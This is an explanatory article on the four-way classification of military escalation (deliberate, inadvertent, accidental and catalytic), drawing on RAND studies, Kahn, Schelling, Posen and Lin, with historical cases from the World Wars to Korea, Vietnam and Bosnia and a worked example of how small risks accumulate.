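# Deliberate, Inadvertent, Accidental and Catalytic Escalation

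## Escalation, thresholds and the origin of the four categories

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. A border skirmish may turn into a war, a war between two states may draw in a third, and a conventional war may turn nuclear. Strategists began to study escalation systematically during the Cold War, when any clash between the United States and the Soviet Union carried some chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. Much of their work concerned how conflicts escalate, because the way to prevent escalation depends on its cause. A threat of retaliation may deter a government that is considering an attack, but it does not help when a bomber crew has lost its way.

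One common scheme divides escalation into four mechanisms. In deliberate escalation, a side acts knowing that it will or may cross a line that matters to someone in the conflict. In inadvertent escalation, a side acts on purpose but does not realise that it is crossing such a line. Accidental escalation begins with an event that the people in command did not intend, such as a navigation error, a malfunction or an unauthorised shot. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others into fighting, or into fighting harder.

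Different writers put the four categories together over some fifty years, in studies of nuclear war, air campaigns and computer attacks, and the categories do not fit together perfectly.

### What counts as escalation

Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gave the fullest definition of escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). They wrote the study for the US Air Force after conflicts escalated out of control in several of its major war games, including one in 2004 in which the escalation surprised both players and controllers. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that "crosses threshold(s) considered significant by one or more of the participants". A threshold is a limit that at least one side treats as marking a new stage of the conflict. More shelling, sorties or deaths therefore count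 as escalation only if at least one participant believes that the conflict has changed in kind.

A more violent act is therefore not always a greater escalation. Germany escalated the First World War when it introduced poison gas. When the Allies began their own gas attacks, gas warfare increased, but neither side saw this as a significant further escalation because Germany had already broken the limit. According to RAND, the firebombing of Tokyo on 9–10 March 1945 caused far more death and damage than any later air attack, including Hiroshima. Hiroshima was nonetheless an escalation, because American and Japanese leaders both saw the atomic bomb as the start of a new phase of the war.

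Matching the enemy can count as escalation, unlike in the gas case. North Vietnamese forces made heavy use of neutral Laos and Cambodia before American forces launched major operations there. Many observers, and the United States itself, still regarded the American operations as a significant escalation. Whether a limit still holds after one side violates it depends on what the people concerned think, and they may judge the two sides differently.

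### Thresholds in the minds of the participants

Opposing sides see some thresholds in much the same way, including the first shot of a crisis, the crossing of an international border and the first use of a nuclear weapon. Even the nuclear threshold, however, is not entirely clear. Cold War planners worried that an enemy might mistake very powerful conventional explosives for a small nuclear attack, and it is debatable whether a nuclear detonation in space, aimed at satellites, would cross the threshold as most people imagine it.

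Other thresholds matter greatly to one side and hardly at all to the other. A Taiwanese declaration of independence would be a grave matter for Beijing, and because other governments know this, it has become a grave matter for them too. States also create thresholds deliberately, by outlawing certain weapons or by adopting war plans that allow only for large-scale fighting, so that an enemy cannot hope to start a small war. One example from RAND is the grouping of chemical, biological and nuclear arms as weapons of mass destruction, despite the enormous difference in their effects.

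In Bosnia in 1995, NATO crossed a threshold it could not see. During Operation Deliberate Force, the alliance's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, the US Navy struck an air-defence target in western Bosnia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, the first used in that conflict. The planners chose the Tomahawk only because it suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took it for a major escalation of NATO's war. They drew a similar conclusion when NATO extended its attacks on air defences from eastern to western Bosnia, a routine step it took once it had enough aircraft.

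An ally's thresholds could be just as hard to predict. Italy refused to let the United States base F-117 stealth fighters on its territory because it considered the move highly escalatory. This dismayed American military leaders, who saw little political difference between dropping a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and dropping the same bomb from an F-16. These episodes are evidence only about perception, since RAND describes no Serb countermove in response to the missiles. But they show that a government can cross a threshold by choosing equipment that its own officers consider routine.

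Better intelligence would not always have helped. The RAND study points out that in many cases the adversary has no settled view to discover, because its leaders form one only when the event occurs. It adds that American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of US satellites, and that American leaders might not know either until it happened.

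This complicates any classification based on intention. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study that keeps the 2008 definition, notes that two sides may have identical information about what happened and still disagree about whether the conflict has escalated. The side that thinks it has will probably assume that the other side meant to escalate, especially in a war or an intense crisis. The same step can therefore be inadvertent to the side that took it and deliberate to the side deciding how to respond.

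### The ladder and its critics

The best-known image of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). Each rung stands for a level of intensity in a confrontation between two nuclear-armed superpowers. A simple ladder of the period might run from normal peacetime through shows of force, limited conventional fighting, full conventional war and limited nuclear war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Kahn's had 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. He offered it as "a generalized (or abstract) scenario" (quoted on the arms control website Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

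The ladder image helps planners ask at which level a war would go well or badly, and whether the enemy could improve its position by moving up. Strategists say a state has escalation dominance if it could prevail on any rung, since its opponent would gain nothing by moving to a different one.

The ladder causes trouble when planners take it literally. Mazarr and colleagues observe that a shared ladder would exist only if both sides recognised the same rungs, put them in the same order and agreed on which one they were standing. RAND points out that it is not obvious whether the first bombardment of a city with ordinary explosives is a higher rung than the first gas attack on a military target, or whether an attempt to kill a nation's leader is more provocative than a grave insult to its religion. Reasonable people would rank these differently, and governments might too. Arms Control Wonk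 adds that the Cold War literature on escalation, exemplified by Kahn, relied heavily on the assumption of rational choice, which might not hold once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

RAND's other objection matters more for the four categories, and it fits in a phrase: "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes purposeful effort. Escalation can happen when nobody is trying, and once a war is under way it is usually easier to escalate than to come back down. The RAND authors preferred to picture a traveller crossing a treacherous mountainside, where the bottom of the slope is the most extreme level of violence. The traveller may have reasons to descend a little way. He may also slip. (In July 1914, they suggest, Europe's policymakers were attempting the crossing at night, in the rain, while wearing sunglasses.)

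Strategists need more than one category of escalation because a conflict can escalate without anyone deciding to escalate it. If every escalation were deliberate, one category would be enough, and the whole problem would be deterrence, which means making escalation look too harmful to whoever chooses it or too unlikely to succeed.

The objection applies more to Kahn's metaphor than to Kahn himself, who worried a good deal about wars that nobody had chosen. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of his writing on nuclear strategy, reprints a 1960 passage about two powers whose forces are both vulnerable to a first strike. Each fears that the other will attack first and knows that the other has the same fear, so a minor crisis or an accident may be enough to start a war. Kahn wanted nuclear powers to be so afraid of accidents that they would accept high operating costs, and even some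 loss of capability, to avoid them.

### Steps and chains

People use the word "escalation" for both a single event and a long process, and the two need separate names. A step is one act or event that crosses a threshold, such as the bombing of Hiroshima. A chain is a series of steps and responses, such as those that lead from a crisis to a general war.

A chain of escalation can include steps of different kinds. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force sent its first raid against Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the sustained bombing of British cities. The chain started with an error and continued through deliberate decisions. Calling all of it accidental would excuse those decisions, while calling it deliberate would obscure how it began. The four categories therefore work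 best when applied to one step at a time, based on what the decision-maker (the person or body with authority to order that step) intended. The RAND study treats it as almost axiomatic that weapons do not escalate by themselves, so in its view every step has a decision-maker whose intent can be examined.

Some chains are hard to treat this way. The American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping was nearly insignificant early in the Second World War but grew until it had wrecked the Japanese economy, and no individual action changed the terms of the conflict. The RAND study calls this escalation too, although it is hard to say where the threshold lay or who crossed it. Mazarr and colleagues accept that a conflict can escalate through the cumulative effect of events, some or all of which look minor in isolation. That description seems right, but it leaves the classifier judging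 a policy carried on over years when he would prefer to judge an order given on a particular day.

### Where the four categories came from

The first classifications, from around 1960, dealt with how a nuclear war might start, a narrower question than the later ones addressed. The Harvard Crimson (1965) reported Kahn's complaint that American planners in the 1950s had given about ninety per cent of their attention to deterring a calculated Soviet surprise attack and the other ten per cent to preventing an accident. Kahn thought this unrealistic. He asked whether only a madman would begin a thermonuclear war or whether sane leaders might decide that it was their least bad choice, and he warned separately against forces that looked prone to accidents or miscalculation. He also posed a choice between two defences. One was invulnerable but carried a one per cent risk of accidental war, and the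 other was safe from accident but open to a clever attack. According to Wohlstetter's summary, most people chose the second. Accident and attack were now separate dangers, and a planner might have to accept a higher risk of one to reduce the other.

Accidental war was also a popular theme. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how one might start. Strategists of the time also used the term catalytic war for a war between two powers that a third had set off.

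Early writers used these terms loosely by later standards, so anyone who applies the present definitions to the older literature will misunderstand parts of it. Writing in the New Left Review in 1962, Goldstein and Miller distinguished intentional war from accidental war, and listed human error, mechanical failure and political misunderstanding as possible causes of accidental war. An analyst today would remove political misunderstanding from that list, since a government that misreads its rival usually acts on purpose. The Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future* uses "inadvertent war" as a heading and gives the larger number of weapons and missiles as one reason to expect more of it, which sounds closer to what people now mean by accidental war.

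"Inadvertent" got its narrower meaning largely from the political scientist Barry Posen. In a 1982 article and a 1991 book, he argued that ordinary NATO operations in a European war might lead Soviet leaders to fear for their nuclear forces. RAND's 2008 study *Dangerous Thresholds* calls his work the preeminent examination of the subject and lists three mechanisms of escalation: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. Schelling was one of the study's reviewers.

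Kahn and his contemporaries had classified the ways a war might begin, whereas Morgan and his colleagues classified acts and events that could occur at any stage of a crisis or war, with or without nuclear weapons. They distinguished deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation because each calls for a different kind of management. A state tries to deter deliberate escalation. It lowers the risk of inadvertent escalation by finding out where the enemy's thresholds lie and making its own clear, and it limits accidents through training, clear rules of engagement and firm control of its forces. None of the three categories covers provocation by a third party.

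In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a report on cyberattack by William Owens, Kenneth Dam and Herbert Lin. Its ninth chapter, *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, uses two of the four names. It discusses national leaders' fear of inadvertent escalation and describes catalytic conflict, in which an instigator attacks one state in a way that makes the victim blame another. The chapter has no accidental category and no list of four, but it does discuss behavior that could fit an accidental category. "Patriotic hackers" may attack a rival country without their government's control, and the rival may mistake their work for an official attack.

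Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) brought the two strands together, listing deliberate, inadvertent, accidental and catalytic escalation. According to his notes, the article draws largely on the 2009 chapter, and the taxonomy is based mostly on RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*. Three of the types therefore appear to come from RAND, and the fourth matches the chapter's catalytic conflict. His example of inadvertent escalation, in which Nation B mistakes Nation A's mild gesture for a major one, repeats the chapter almost word for word. Catalytic escalation was an obvious category to include in an article about computer networks, where an attacker can easily hide his identity or pose as someone else.

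Lin defines escalation as a change from a lower to a higher level of conflict, in scope or intensity, without carrying over the thresholds in RAND's definition. He does use thresholds elsewhere in the article to explain how one side can misread another, and he calls the move from computer attacks to physical force an important threshold. Read strictly, his definition would count the Allied gas attacks as escalation, while RAND's would not. RAND's definition suits the four categories better, because inadvertent escalation makes little sense without a threshold that someone can overlook.

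The fourth category did not become standard either. In research finished in 2023 and published in 2025, Mazarr and colleagues divide escalation into intended and unintended, with the unintended kind including at least inadvertent and accidental escalation. They largely set aside true accidents because they wanted to identify what leads states to act. Their framework includes third parties as one of fifteen risk factors, with a question about whether the behaviour of allies, partners or proxies aggravates tensions or creates the basis for a wider war.

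Catalytic escalation arguably belongs apart from the other three categories, because it depends on who set two parties against each other rather than on what the decision-maker intended and understood. In Lin's example, Party C strikes Party A and makes the attack look like Party B's, and A then retaliates against B. A intends the retaliation and may know that it crosses a threshold, so the same act can be both deliberate escalation by A and part of a catalytic escalation by C.

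## Deliberate escalation

In Lin's example, Party A retaliates against Party B. The attack is deliberate escalation only if the leaders who ordered it meant to carry it out and recognised that it would or might cross a threshold. According to RAND, such leaders judge the act worth doing "in spite of—or because of" its escalatory character.

Deliberate escalation requires an intended act, which excludes escalation caused by a lost bomber crew or an unauthorised shot. The actor must also recognise that the act crosses a threshold. NATO's Tomahawk strike in Bosnia was not deliberate escalation because its planners saw no threshold in their choice of missile.

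The foresight condition is fairly easy to meet. A leader meets it if he thinks an act may cross a threshold. He may find the enemy's threshold absurd, as long as he knows the enemy takes it seriously. He also does not have to predict what happens next. If he expects the enemy to give way and the enemy fights harder, he has made a bad decision, but he has still escalated deliberately.

RAND accepts, however, that leaders may consider the danger of escalation and still misjudge its nature or severity so badly that their act looks more like inadvertent escalation. A government that expects a diplomatic protest but provokes an invasion foresaw a reaction without recognizing the important threshold it would cross.

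Some theorists assume this difficulty away. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, credit Schelling with treating escalation as the deliberate violation of a "saliency", a barrier that stands out to both sides. In their own game-theoretic model, both players always know whether someone has crossed the barrier and understand that crossing it is a substantial escalation, so neither can cross it by oversight. This simplification is reasonable when the barrier is an international border, but poor when it is the choice between two kinds of missile.

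### Intending and foreseeing

Deliberate escalation requires an intended act, but the person acting need only foresee that it will cross the threshold, and may regret that it does. A person intends an outcome if it is his goal or a means to that goal, and merely foresees it if he expects it as a side effect of pursuing the goal.

Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War shows why the definition has to allow for escalation that the actor regrets. German submarines sank merchant ships without observing the older rules for attacks on commerce, in order to strangle the British war economy. The campaign's escalatory character did not serve that purpose. RAND considers it incidental or even a drawback, because aggrieved neutral states might side with Britain. (The United States, the most important of them, declared war on Germany in April 1917.) German leaders would presumably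 have preferred to sink the same ships without offending any neutral state.

The Germans still escalated deliberately in their submarine campaign, because they knew they were breaking a limit that others valued and judged the gain worth it. If the category covered only leaders who wanted to cross a threshold, the campaign would not fit anywhere in the scheme, since it was not an accident and the Germans had not overlooked the threshold.

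One way to tell the two attitudes apart is to ask whether the act would still appeal to the side committing it if it crossed no threshold. Germany would have found the submarine campaign more attractive in that case. But terrorists and insurgents often escalate to attract attention or to provoke an overreaction that brings them sympathy and recruits, so an attack that nobody saw as an escalation would be of little use to them.

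A government's attitude toward escalation depends on the threshold involved, and it can want to cross one threshold while trying to avoid another in the same campaign. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam, it wanted the government in Hanoi to see the bombing as an escalation, but it also restricted the campaign heavily to avoid bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war.

Whether an act meets the foresight condition also depends on when it happens. In the First World War, a government that ordered its submarines to ignore the old rules knowingly broke a limit. By the outbreak of the Second World War, that limit was much weaker. The world no longer expected submarines to follow the old rules, and neither the German nor the American campaign looked dramatically escalatory.

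### Instrumental and suggestive motives

RAND divides the reasons for deliberate escalation into two broad groups. A side escalates for instrumental reasons when it expects the act itself to improve its position, by making victory more likely or ending the war sooner. It may storm a building because negotiations with hostage-takers have failed, or invade a country because a blockade is not working. Sometimes it is desperate, as Japan was when it sent kamikaze pilots against American ships. The expected gain is usually physical, but Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War almost entirely for psychological or political effect.

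In suggestive escalation, a side crosses one threshold to persuade its opponent or a third party that it will or may cross others later. A threat alone can be escalation, but only if making it crosses a threshold, however terrible the threatened act would be.

RAND's main example is Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965. The United States wanted to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. American planners gradually chose more important targets, moved the attacks closer to the capital, and increased the number of sorties and the weight of bombs. They hoped North Vietnamese leaders would foresee further escalation and give in before the losses became prohibitive. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) traces the approach to Schelling's ideas about coercion, which reached the Johnson administration through his friend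 and protégé John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense.

The signal was less clear than Washington intended. RAND doubts that a clearer one would have worked, because the United States was never willing to inflict enough destruction to change Hanoi's commitment to the war in the south. While the bombing was still going on, Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that it might make North Vietnam more eager to reduce its support for the insurgents but also made it harder to do so, because any concession would now look like submission. Critics complained that President Johnson had not made his demands clear, but Schelling thought vagueness might help, since a government can meet a vague demand with less embarrassment. He also suspected that Washington might not know exactly what it wanted Hanoi to do.

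A failed signal is still deliberate escalation, because the category depends on what the sender intended and recognised. Suggestive escalation almost always meets the foresight condition, since a government can hardly use a threshold as a signal without noticing it. An instrumental act may not meet that condition, because an officer thinking only about destroying a radar station may not consider how the enemy will interpret the attack.

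The pattern of an air campaign does not reveal the motive behind it. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 escalated gradually, but nobody had planned it that way, and it succeeded. A single attack can also have more than one motive. In the Doolittle raid of 1942, American bombers took off from an aircraft carrier and struck Japan. The raid raised morale in the United States and signaled to the Japanese that more attacks would come. Japan moved significant forces to defend its home islands long before it faced a serious threat there.

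A few cases fit neither group well. RAND describes deliberate escalation as something a side does because it expects, or at least hopes, to end up better off. But it also suggests that Iraq may have pumped Kuwaiti oil into the Persian Gulf in the last days of the 1991 war simply to do damage. If so, deliberate escalation typically involves a hope of advantage but does not require one. Motives matter more for deterrence than for the definition, because a threat that would stop a government seeking a military gain may not stop one trying to send a message.

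### Brinkmanship

RAND classifies brinkmanship as a form of suggestive escalation. Unlike the American planners of Rolling Thunder, who decided how many bombs to drop on North Vietnam, a side that uses brinkmanship deliberately creates a risk it does not fully control. The word came from the American politician Adlai Stevenson, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), and the brink became Schelling's central metaphor.

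Brinkmanship is meant to make nuclear threats credible. A government that would itself perish in a nuclear war cannot convincingly threaten to start one. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never order a nuclear war may still be able to take a step that makes one more likely.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes a threat in which the "risk is intended, but not the disaster." Two people are in a boat, and one wants the other to row. If he threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both, the other will not believe him. The threat becomes more impressive if he starts rocking the boat, because it may now capsize whether he wants it to or not.

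He contrasted this with steady pressure. Cutting off the water supply to the American base at Guantánamo in Cuba would do a known amount of harm each day. Flying dangerously close to an airliner on its way to Berlin does no harm unless the aircraft collide, but a collision would be so grave that even a small chance of it is serious. An automatic threat differs from both, since it leaves nothing to chance once the other side has done what was forbidden.

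For brinkmanship to make sense, the side that creates the risk must be willing to run it too. The opponent must also be able to comply before the accumulated risk becomes intolerable. Schelling also warned that both sides may wrongly believe the other can still stop in time.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard case. By placing a naval quarantine around Cuba, President Kennedy raised the possibility that someone would start shooting. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), list several other events that made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control. A confused American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace in a U-2 spy plane, a missile fired without Moscow's authorisation shot down another U-2 over Cuba, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. In the usual interpretation, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave way because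 he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk.

Schelling had taken the idea further the year before, during the crisis over West Berlin. He argued in a memo, which Kennedy read in July 1961, that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets to convey risk and resolve to Soviet leaders, with the destruction itself incidental. Gavin quotes an objection from Paul Nitze, a defence official under Kennedy, who asked what the other side was supposed to do next. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would reply with twelve, and eventually someone would decide that the point was to strike first. Nitze called it "kind of a mug's game". Each step would be deliberate, but the exchange might end in a general war that neither government had wanted at the start.

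It is unclear how often leaders have practised brinkmanship. Kilgour and Zagare argue that the view of crises as competitions in risk-taking lacks empirical support, since American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War. They add that theorists never specified precisely how events would get out of control. The leaders' caution is ambiguous evidence, because leaders who believed in a shared risk of disaster would also have been cautious, but it suggests that few of them looked for risks to exploit.

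### How small risks accumulate

Schelling's warning about accumulated risk is easier to see with hypothetical numbers. Suppose two navies confront each other in a disputed strait. Their ships manoeuvre at close quarters every day, with a 0.5% daily chance of a collision or stray shot that leads to a war neither government would order.

The chance of getting through one day safely is 99.5%, or 0.995. The chance of getting through twenty days safely is 0.995 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.905. The chance of disaster at some point in the twenty days is therefore about 9.5%. In general, if each round carries a risk p and there are n rounds, the total risk is

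1 − (1 − p)^n.

A leader can also use the formula to set a time limit. If he will accept a total risk of 2%, he can stay in the strait for four days. After 139 days, war is more likely than not to have started.

This assumes that the daily risk is constant and that each day is independent of the others. In a real crisis, the risk would probably rise as crews grew tired and governments put more forces on alert. If it started at 0.5% and rose by half a percentage point each day, the cumulative risk after ten days would be about 24%, compared with 4.9% at the constant rate. Nobody knows the actual daily risk in any real crisis. Gavin finds little historical evidence that accidents have been a primary cause of modern wars, which suggests that the risk may often be very low.

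The leader in this example knowingly accepts each day's risk, but it is less clear that he knowingly accepts the total. Each morning, the risk of one more day is only 0.5%, however many days have already passed safely. If he reconsiders daily, he may decide twenty times that 0.5% is tolerable without ever asking himself whether he would accept the combined 9.5%. He would have knowingly accepted the total if he had been shown that figure and ordered a twenty-day operation at the start.

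### Whether the disaster is deliberate

Suppose a leader sends out a fleet, and a young officer in it fires on another ship without orders because he wrongly believes it is about to ram his own. Did the leader escalate deliberately?

There is a good case for calling the escalation deliberate. He sent the ships into the strait precisely because something like this might happen, and his threat would have had no force without that risk. He recognised that the operation might lead to shooting, which is all the foresight condition requires. Calling the shot an accident would also let him benefit from the danger while nothing went wrong and avoid responsibility when something did.

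The argument against calling this deliberate escalation is that he neither ordered the shot nor wanted it, and would have stopped it if he could. Deliberate escalation requires an intended act, and he intended only the manoeuvring. Also, every government that keeps armed forces knows that they will sometimes have accidents. If knowingly running a risk were enough, almost every military accident would count as deliberate escalation, and the category would be of little use.

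Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different events. Sending the fleet was deliberate escalation if the leader recognised that doing so would or might itself cross a threshold. The shot can be called an accepted risk, because he did not intend it but knowingly accepted a chance that it would happen. This term distinguishes the shot from a step he ordered and from a mishap he had never considered. RAND has no name for this category, but it describes a similar idea when it discusses policies that are not directly escalatory but make escalatory accidents more likely.

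Leaders accept risks for different reasons. In brinkmanship, a government creates danger on purpose. A government that chose Kahn's invulnerable defence, with its one per cent risk of accidental war, would accept the danger only to get something else it wanted. Both governments would still have accepted the risk, just as the terrorist and the German submarine planner both escalated deliberately.

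The political scientist Robert Powell objected to Schelling's theory. If leaders stay in control, he argued, a chance event such as a shot at sea leads to nuclear war only if one of them then does something irrational, and if that is implausible, nothing has really been left to chance. Pauly and McDermott agree that someone must still choose to escalate, unless a doomsday machine removes the choice, but they think an irrational choice is plausible. Fear, anger or humiliation may lead a person to order an attack they would reject after calmly weighing the consequences. Pauly and McDermott argue that each side knows this about the other, and that this uncertainty gives brinkmanship its force.

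If they are right, the risk that a leader accepts at the brink includes other people's decisions. If the rival government answers the officer's shot with a nuclear strike, its leaders will have escalated deliberately, and the leader who sent the fleet will have accepted the risk that they would. The risk may also include his own later decisions, because Pauly and McDermott count a leader's imperfect self-control among the sources of danger. A leader who starts a confrontation hoping to keep his temper may lose it. If he then orders an attack knowing that it crosses a threshold, he has escalated deliberately, even if he had hoped never to give that order.

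## Inadvertent escalation

A leader escalates inadvertently when he orders an attack without realizing that it crosses a threshold. This differs from accidental escalation because he intended the attack and his forces carried out the order correctly.

RAND describes the threshold in inadvertent escalation as one that matters to the adversary but "appears insignificant or is invisible" to the side that crosses it. A threat of retaliation does not help prevent this, because that side's leader does not realise he has a choice to make.

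### Two ways to miss a threshold

RAND distinguishes two failures, which can occur together. In one, a leader misjudges how the opponent will see his action. NATO's planners in Bosnia, for example, knew what their Tomahawk missiles would hit and how much damage they would do, but not how the Serbs would interpret the strikes.

A leader may also misjudge the consequences of an action. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, ordered the army to carry out its mobilisation plan while he was still trying to keep Britain out of the coming war. The plan was inflexible and required a German force to cross the Belgian border and seize the transport hub of Liège, which would activate Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium. The treaty was well known, but according to RAND, the chancellor did not know that mobilising against France meant marching into Belgium, and only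 the German army could have told him.

Escalation is inadvertent when a leader misjudges what his own action involves, such as where troops will march once ordered or what else will stop working when a radar is destroyed. If he knew the action would cross a threshold, the escalation is deliberate, even if the enemy's reply surprises him.

### Lin's X, Y and Z

Lin describes inadvertent escalation schematically. Nation A does X, expecting Nation B to respond with Y, but B does Z, which is much more escalatory than Y. In a fuller version, A intends X as a minor action to show mild displeasure and expects an equally mild Y. B sees X as a major escalation and responds with Z. A finds Z far out of proportion and escalates in turn. Lin attributes such misreadings to incomplete information, the lack of a shared frame of reference, or a line that one side has drawn without the other's knowledge.

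Suppose A disables the scheduling computers at one of B's ports for an afternoon because of a fishing dispute. A expects B to do something similar to one of A's ports. Instead, B's government concludes that a blockade has begun and sends its navy to seize A's merchant ships.

The shorter version of the schema leaves out what A thought of X, so it does not settle how to classify X. If A knew that attacking a port would cross a line but expected a weaker reply than it got, it escalated deliberately and made a poor forecast. Lin's definition adds the missing condition that A did not believe its action was escalatory. The classification therefore depends on what A recognised when it did X, and the difference between Y and Z is only evidence of that.

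An act can be inadvertent escalation even if it draws no strong reply. The Tomahawk strike was an escalation because the Serbs believed that the war had changed, whether or not they responded. But a side that receives no strong reply may never learn that it crossed a threshold.

B's reply may be deliberate or inadvertent escalation. If B knows that seizing ships takes the dispute from computers to physical force, Z is deliberate. But B may think that A has already begun a blockade and that B is only responding in kind, as the Allies did when they answered gas with gas. A thinks it made a small gesture, so it sees the seizure as a large escalation. Z is then inadvertent too, and the conflict can keep growing through steps that each side thinks only match the other's.

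### Posen's argument

In Lin's fuller version, B misunderstands A and therefore responds strongly. Posen, by contrast, described a war in which the Soviet Union might understand NATO's operations well enough and still resort to nuclear weapons.

NATO hoped to keep a war in Europe conventional for as long as possible. In such a war, it would attack Soviet air-defence radars, and the US Navy would hunt Soviet submarines in Arctic waters, including those carrying nuclear ballistic missiles. These operations had conventional purposes. One argument for threatening the missile submarines was that the Soviet navy would have to keep its attack submarines at home to protect them, instead of sending them to sink Allied shipping in the Atlantic.

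The losses would also weaken the Soviet nuclear deterrent. Losing its radars would give Moscow less warning of an American nuclear strike, and losing its missile submarines would leave it with fewer weapons likely to survive one. Even if Soviet leaders did not expect such a strike, they could see that they would soon be helpless against one, and they might use nuclear weapons before that happened. In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, an interview with Filipoff, Posen mentions the more limited possibility that they would use nuclear weapons to warn the United States to back off.

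Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, described pressures that could drive leaders toward decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". In his scenario, however, the Soviet leaders would knowingly cross the nuclear threshold because they judged it better than waiting, so this last step would be deliberate.

Posen uses "inadvertent escalation" for the whole chain of events in which a conventional war becomes nuclear, although neither government wanted that at the start. RAND uses it for a single step, which in this chain is NATO's attack on the radars and submarines. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who confuses them may conclude that a government can launch nuclear missiles without realising that it is escalating.

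Posen's usage has the practical advantage of separating out cases in which deterrence could backfire. Deterrence is the normal way to prevent a deliberate step, but the Soviet leaders in his scenario would be acting out of fear, and more threats could make them more afraid. *Pathways to Disaster* (van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, 2023) makes this point about Russia during its war in Ukraine. It follows Posen in reserving "inadvertent escalation" for conventional actions that unintentionally trigger a nuclear response. That definition suits the paper's subject, but it leaves no name for the Tomahawk strike or any other unnoticed step in a war that stays conventional.

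It is less certain that NATO's own step would have been inadvertent. In the interview, Posen says the Soviets knew exactly what the US Navy was going to do and planned to turn the Barents Sea into a defended bastion. Advocates of the naval strategy believed the threat to Soviet submarines helped to deter a Soviet attack. Officers who valued the threat for that reason must have understood how much the submarines mattered to Moscow. A president who approved the campaign as an ordinary naval operation might not have, and Posen says civilians of the time seldom looked at operational plans themselves.

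Soviet leaders had a reason not to correct such an oversight. RAND points out that an American political scientist could easily publish a warning that conventional war might expose the Soviet Union to a nuclear first strike, but it would have been unthinkable for Moscow to say so.

The war never happened, and Posen knows of no in-depth study of the Soviet archives that would show how the strategy affected Moscow. His argument shows that Soviet leaders would have had reason to be afraid, but it cannot show what they would have done.

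### Sensors and communications that serve both kinds of forces

James Acton, a scholar of nuclear policy, made a related argument about the systems that armed forces use to detect attacks and pass on orders. Many of these systems now serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment summary of his work uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes that are meant to hamper an enemy's conventional operations but, because they hit shared systems, also hamper its nuclear operations.

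An incidental attack can produce the fear that Posen described. It can also produce what Acton calls misinterpreted warning, in which the victim draws a false conclusion about the attacker's plans. Suppose American missile defences are intercepting conventional missiles that Russia is firing at targets in Europe. Russia might attack the American early-warning system to weaken those defences. The United States also relies on that system to detect a nuclear attack, so it might conclude that Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

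Russia's strike in this example would be inadvertent escalation if its leaders thought only about the missile defences. It would be deliberate if they realised that Washington might see the strike as preparation for nuclear war and went ahead anyway, even though the missiles, the target and the American response could be identical.

Such strikes could come early in a war. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) report that the United States, Russia and China increasingly rely on command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, and that all three countries' military doctrines call for attacks on command systems in a conventional conflict. According to the Carnegie Endowment's volume on entanglement, the Soviet Union and later Russia placed nuclear and general-purpose forces together for economic and administrative reasons, not to deter conventional strikes by raising the threat of nuclear escalation.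 A state that mixes its forces to save money may not have considered how an attack on them would look, so it may not think to warn anyone.

Governments have become more aware of the problem. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* quotes the US Defense Department's 2019 report on Chinese military power, which acknowledged that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could "inadvertently degrade" its command of nuclear forces. The report added that this could put China under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. An American commander who ordered such an attack after reading that passage could not claim to have overlooked the threshold.

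### Korea in 1950

RAND counts China's entry into the Korean War among the most significant real cases of inadvertent escalation. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and UN forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur drove the invaders out. In October the UN forces continued into North Korea. China then sent in its own army, which reversed the UN advance, and two more years of attrition followed.

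Scholars disagree about which threshold the UN forces crossed. Some accounts hold that they provoked China by approaching the Yalu, the river on its border with Korea, and others that they did so by crossing the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas. Allen Whiting argued for the parallel in a 1960 book, and many Western scholars accepted his argument. RAND cites a 1992 article by the political scientist Thomas Christensen, based on Mao Zedong's telegrams, as evidence for the same view.

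Which step needs classifying depends on where the threshold was. If it was the Yalu, the step was the advance toward the border, and a halt farther south might have kept China out. If it was the parallel, the step came earlier, when American troops entered North Korea under an order President Truman had approved on 27 September.

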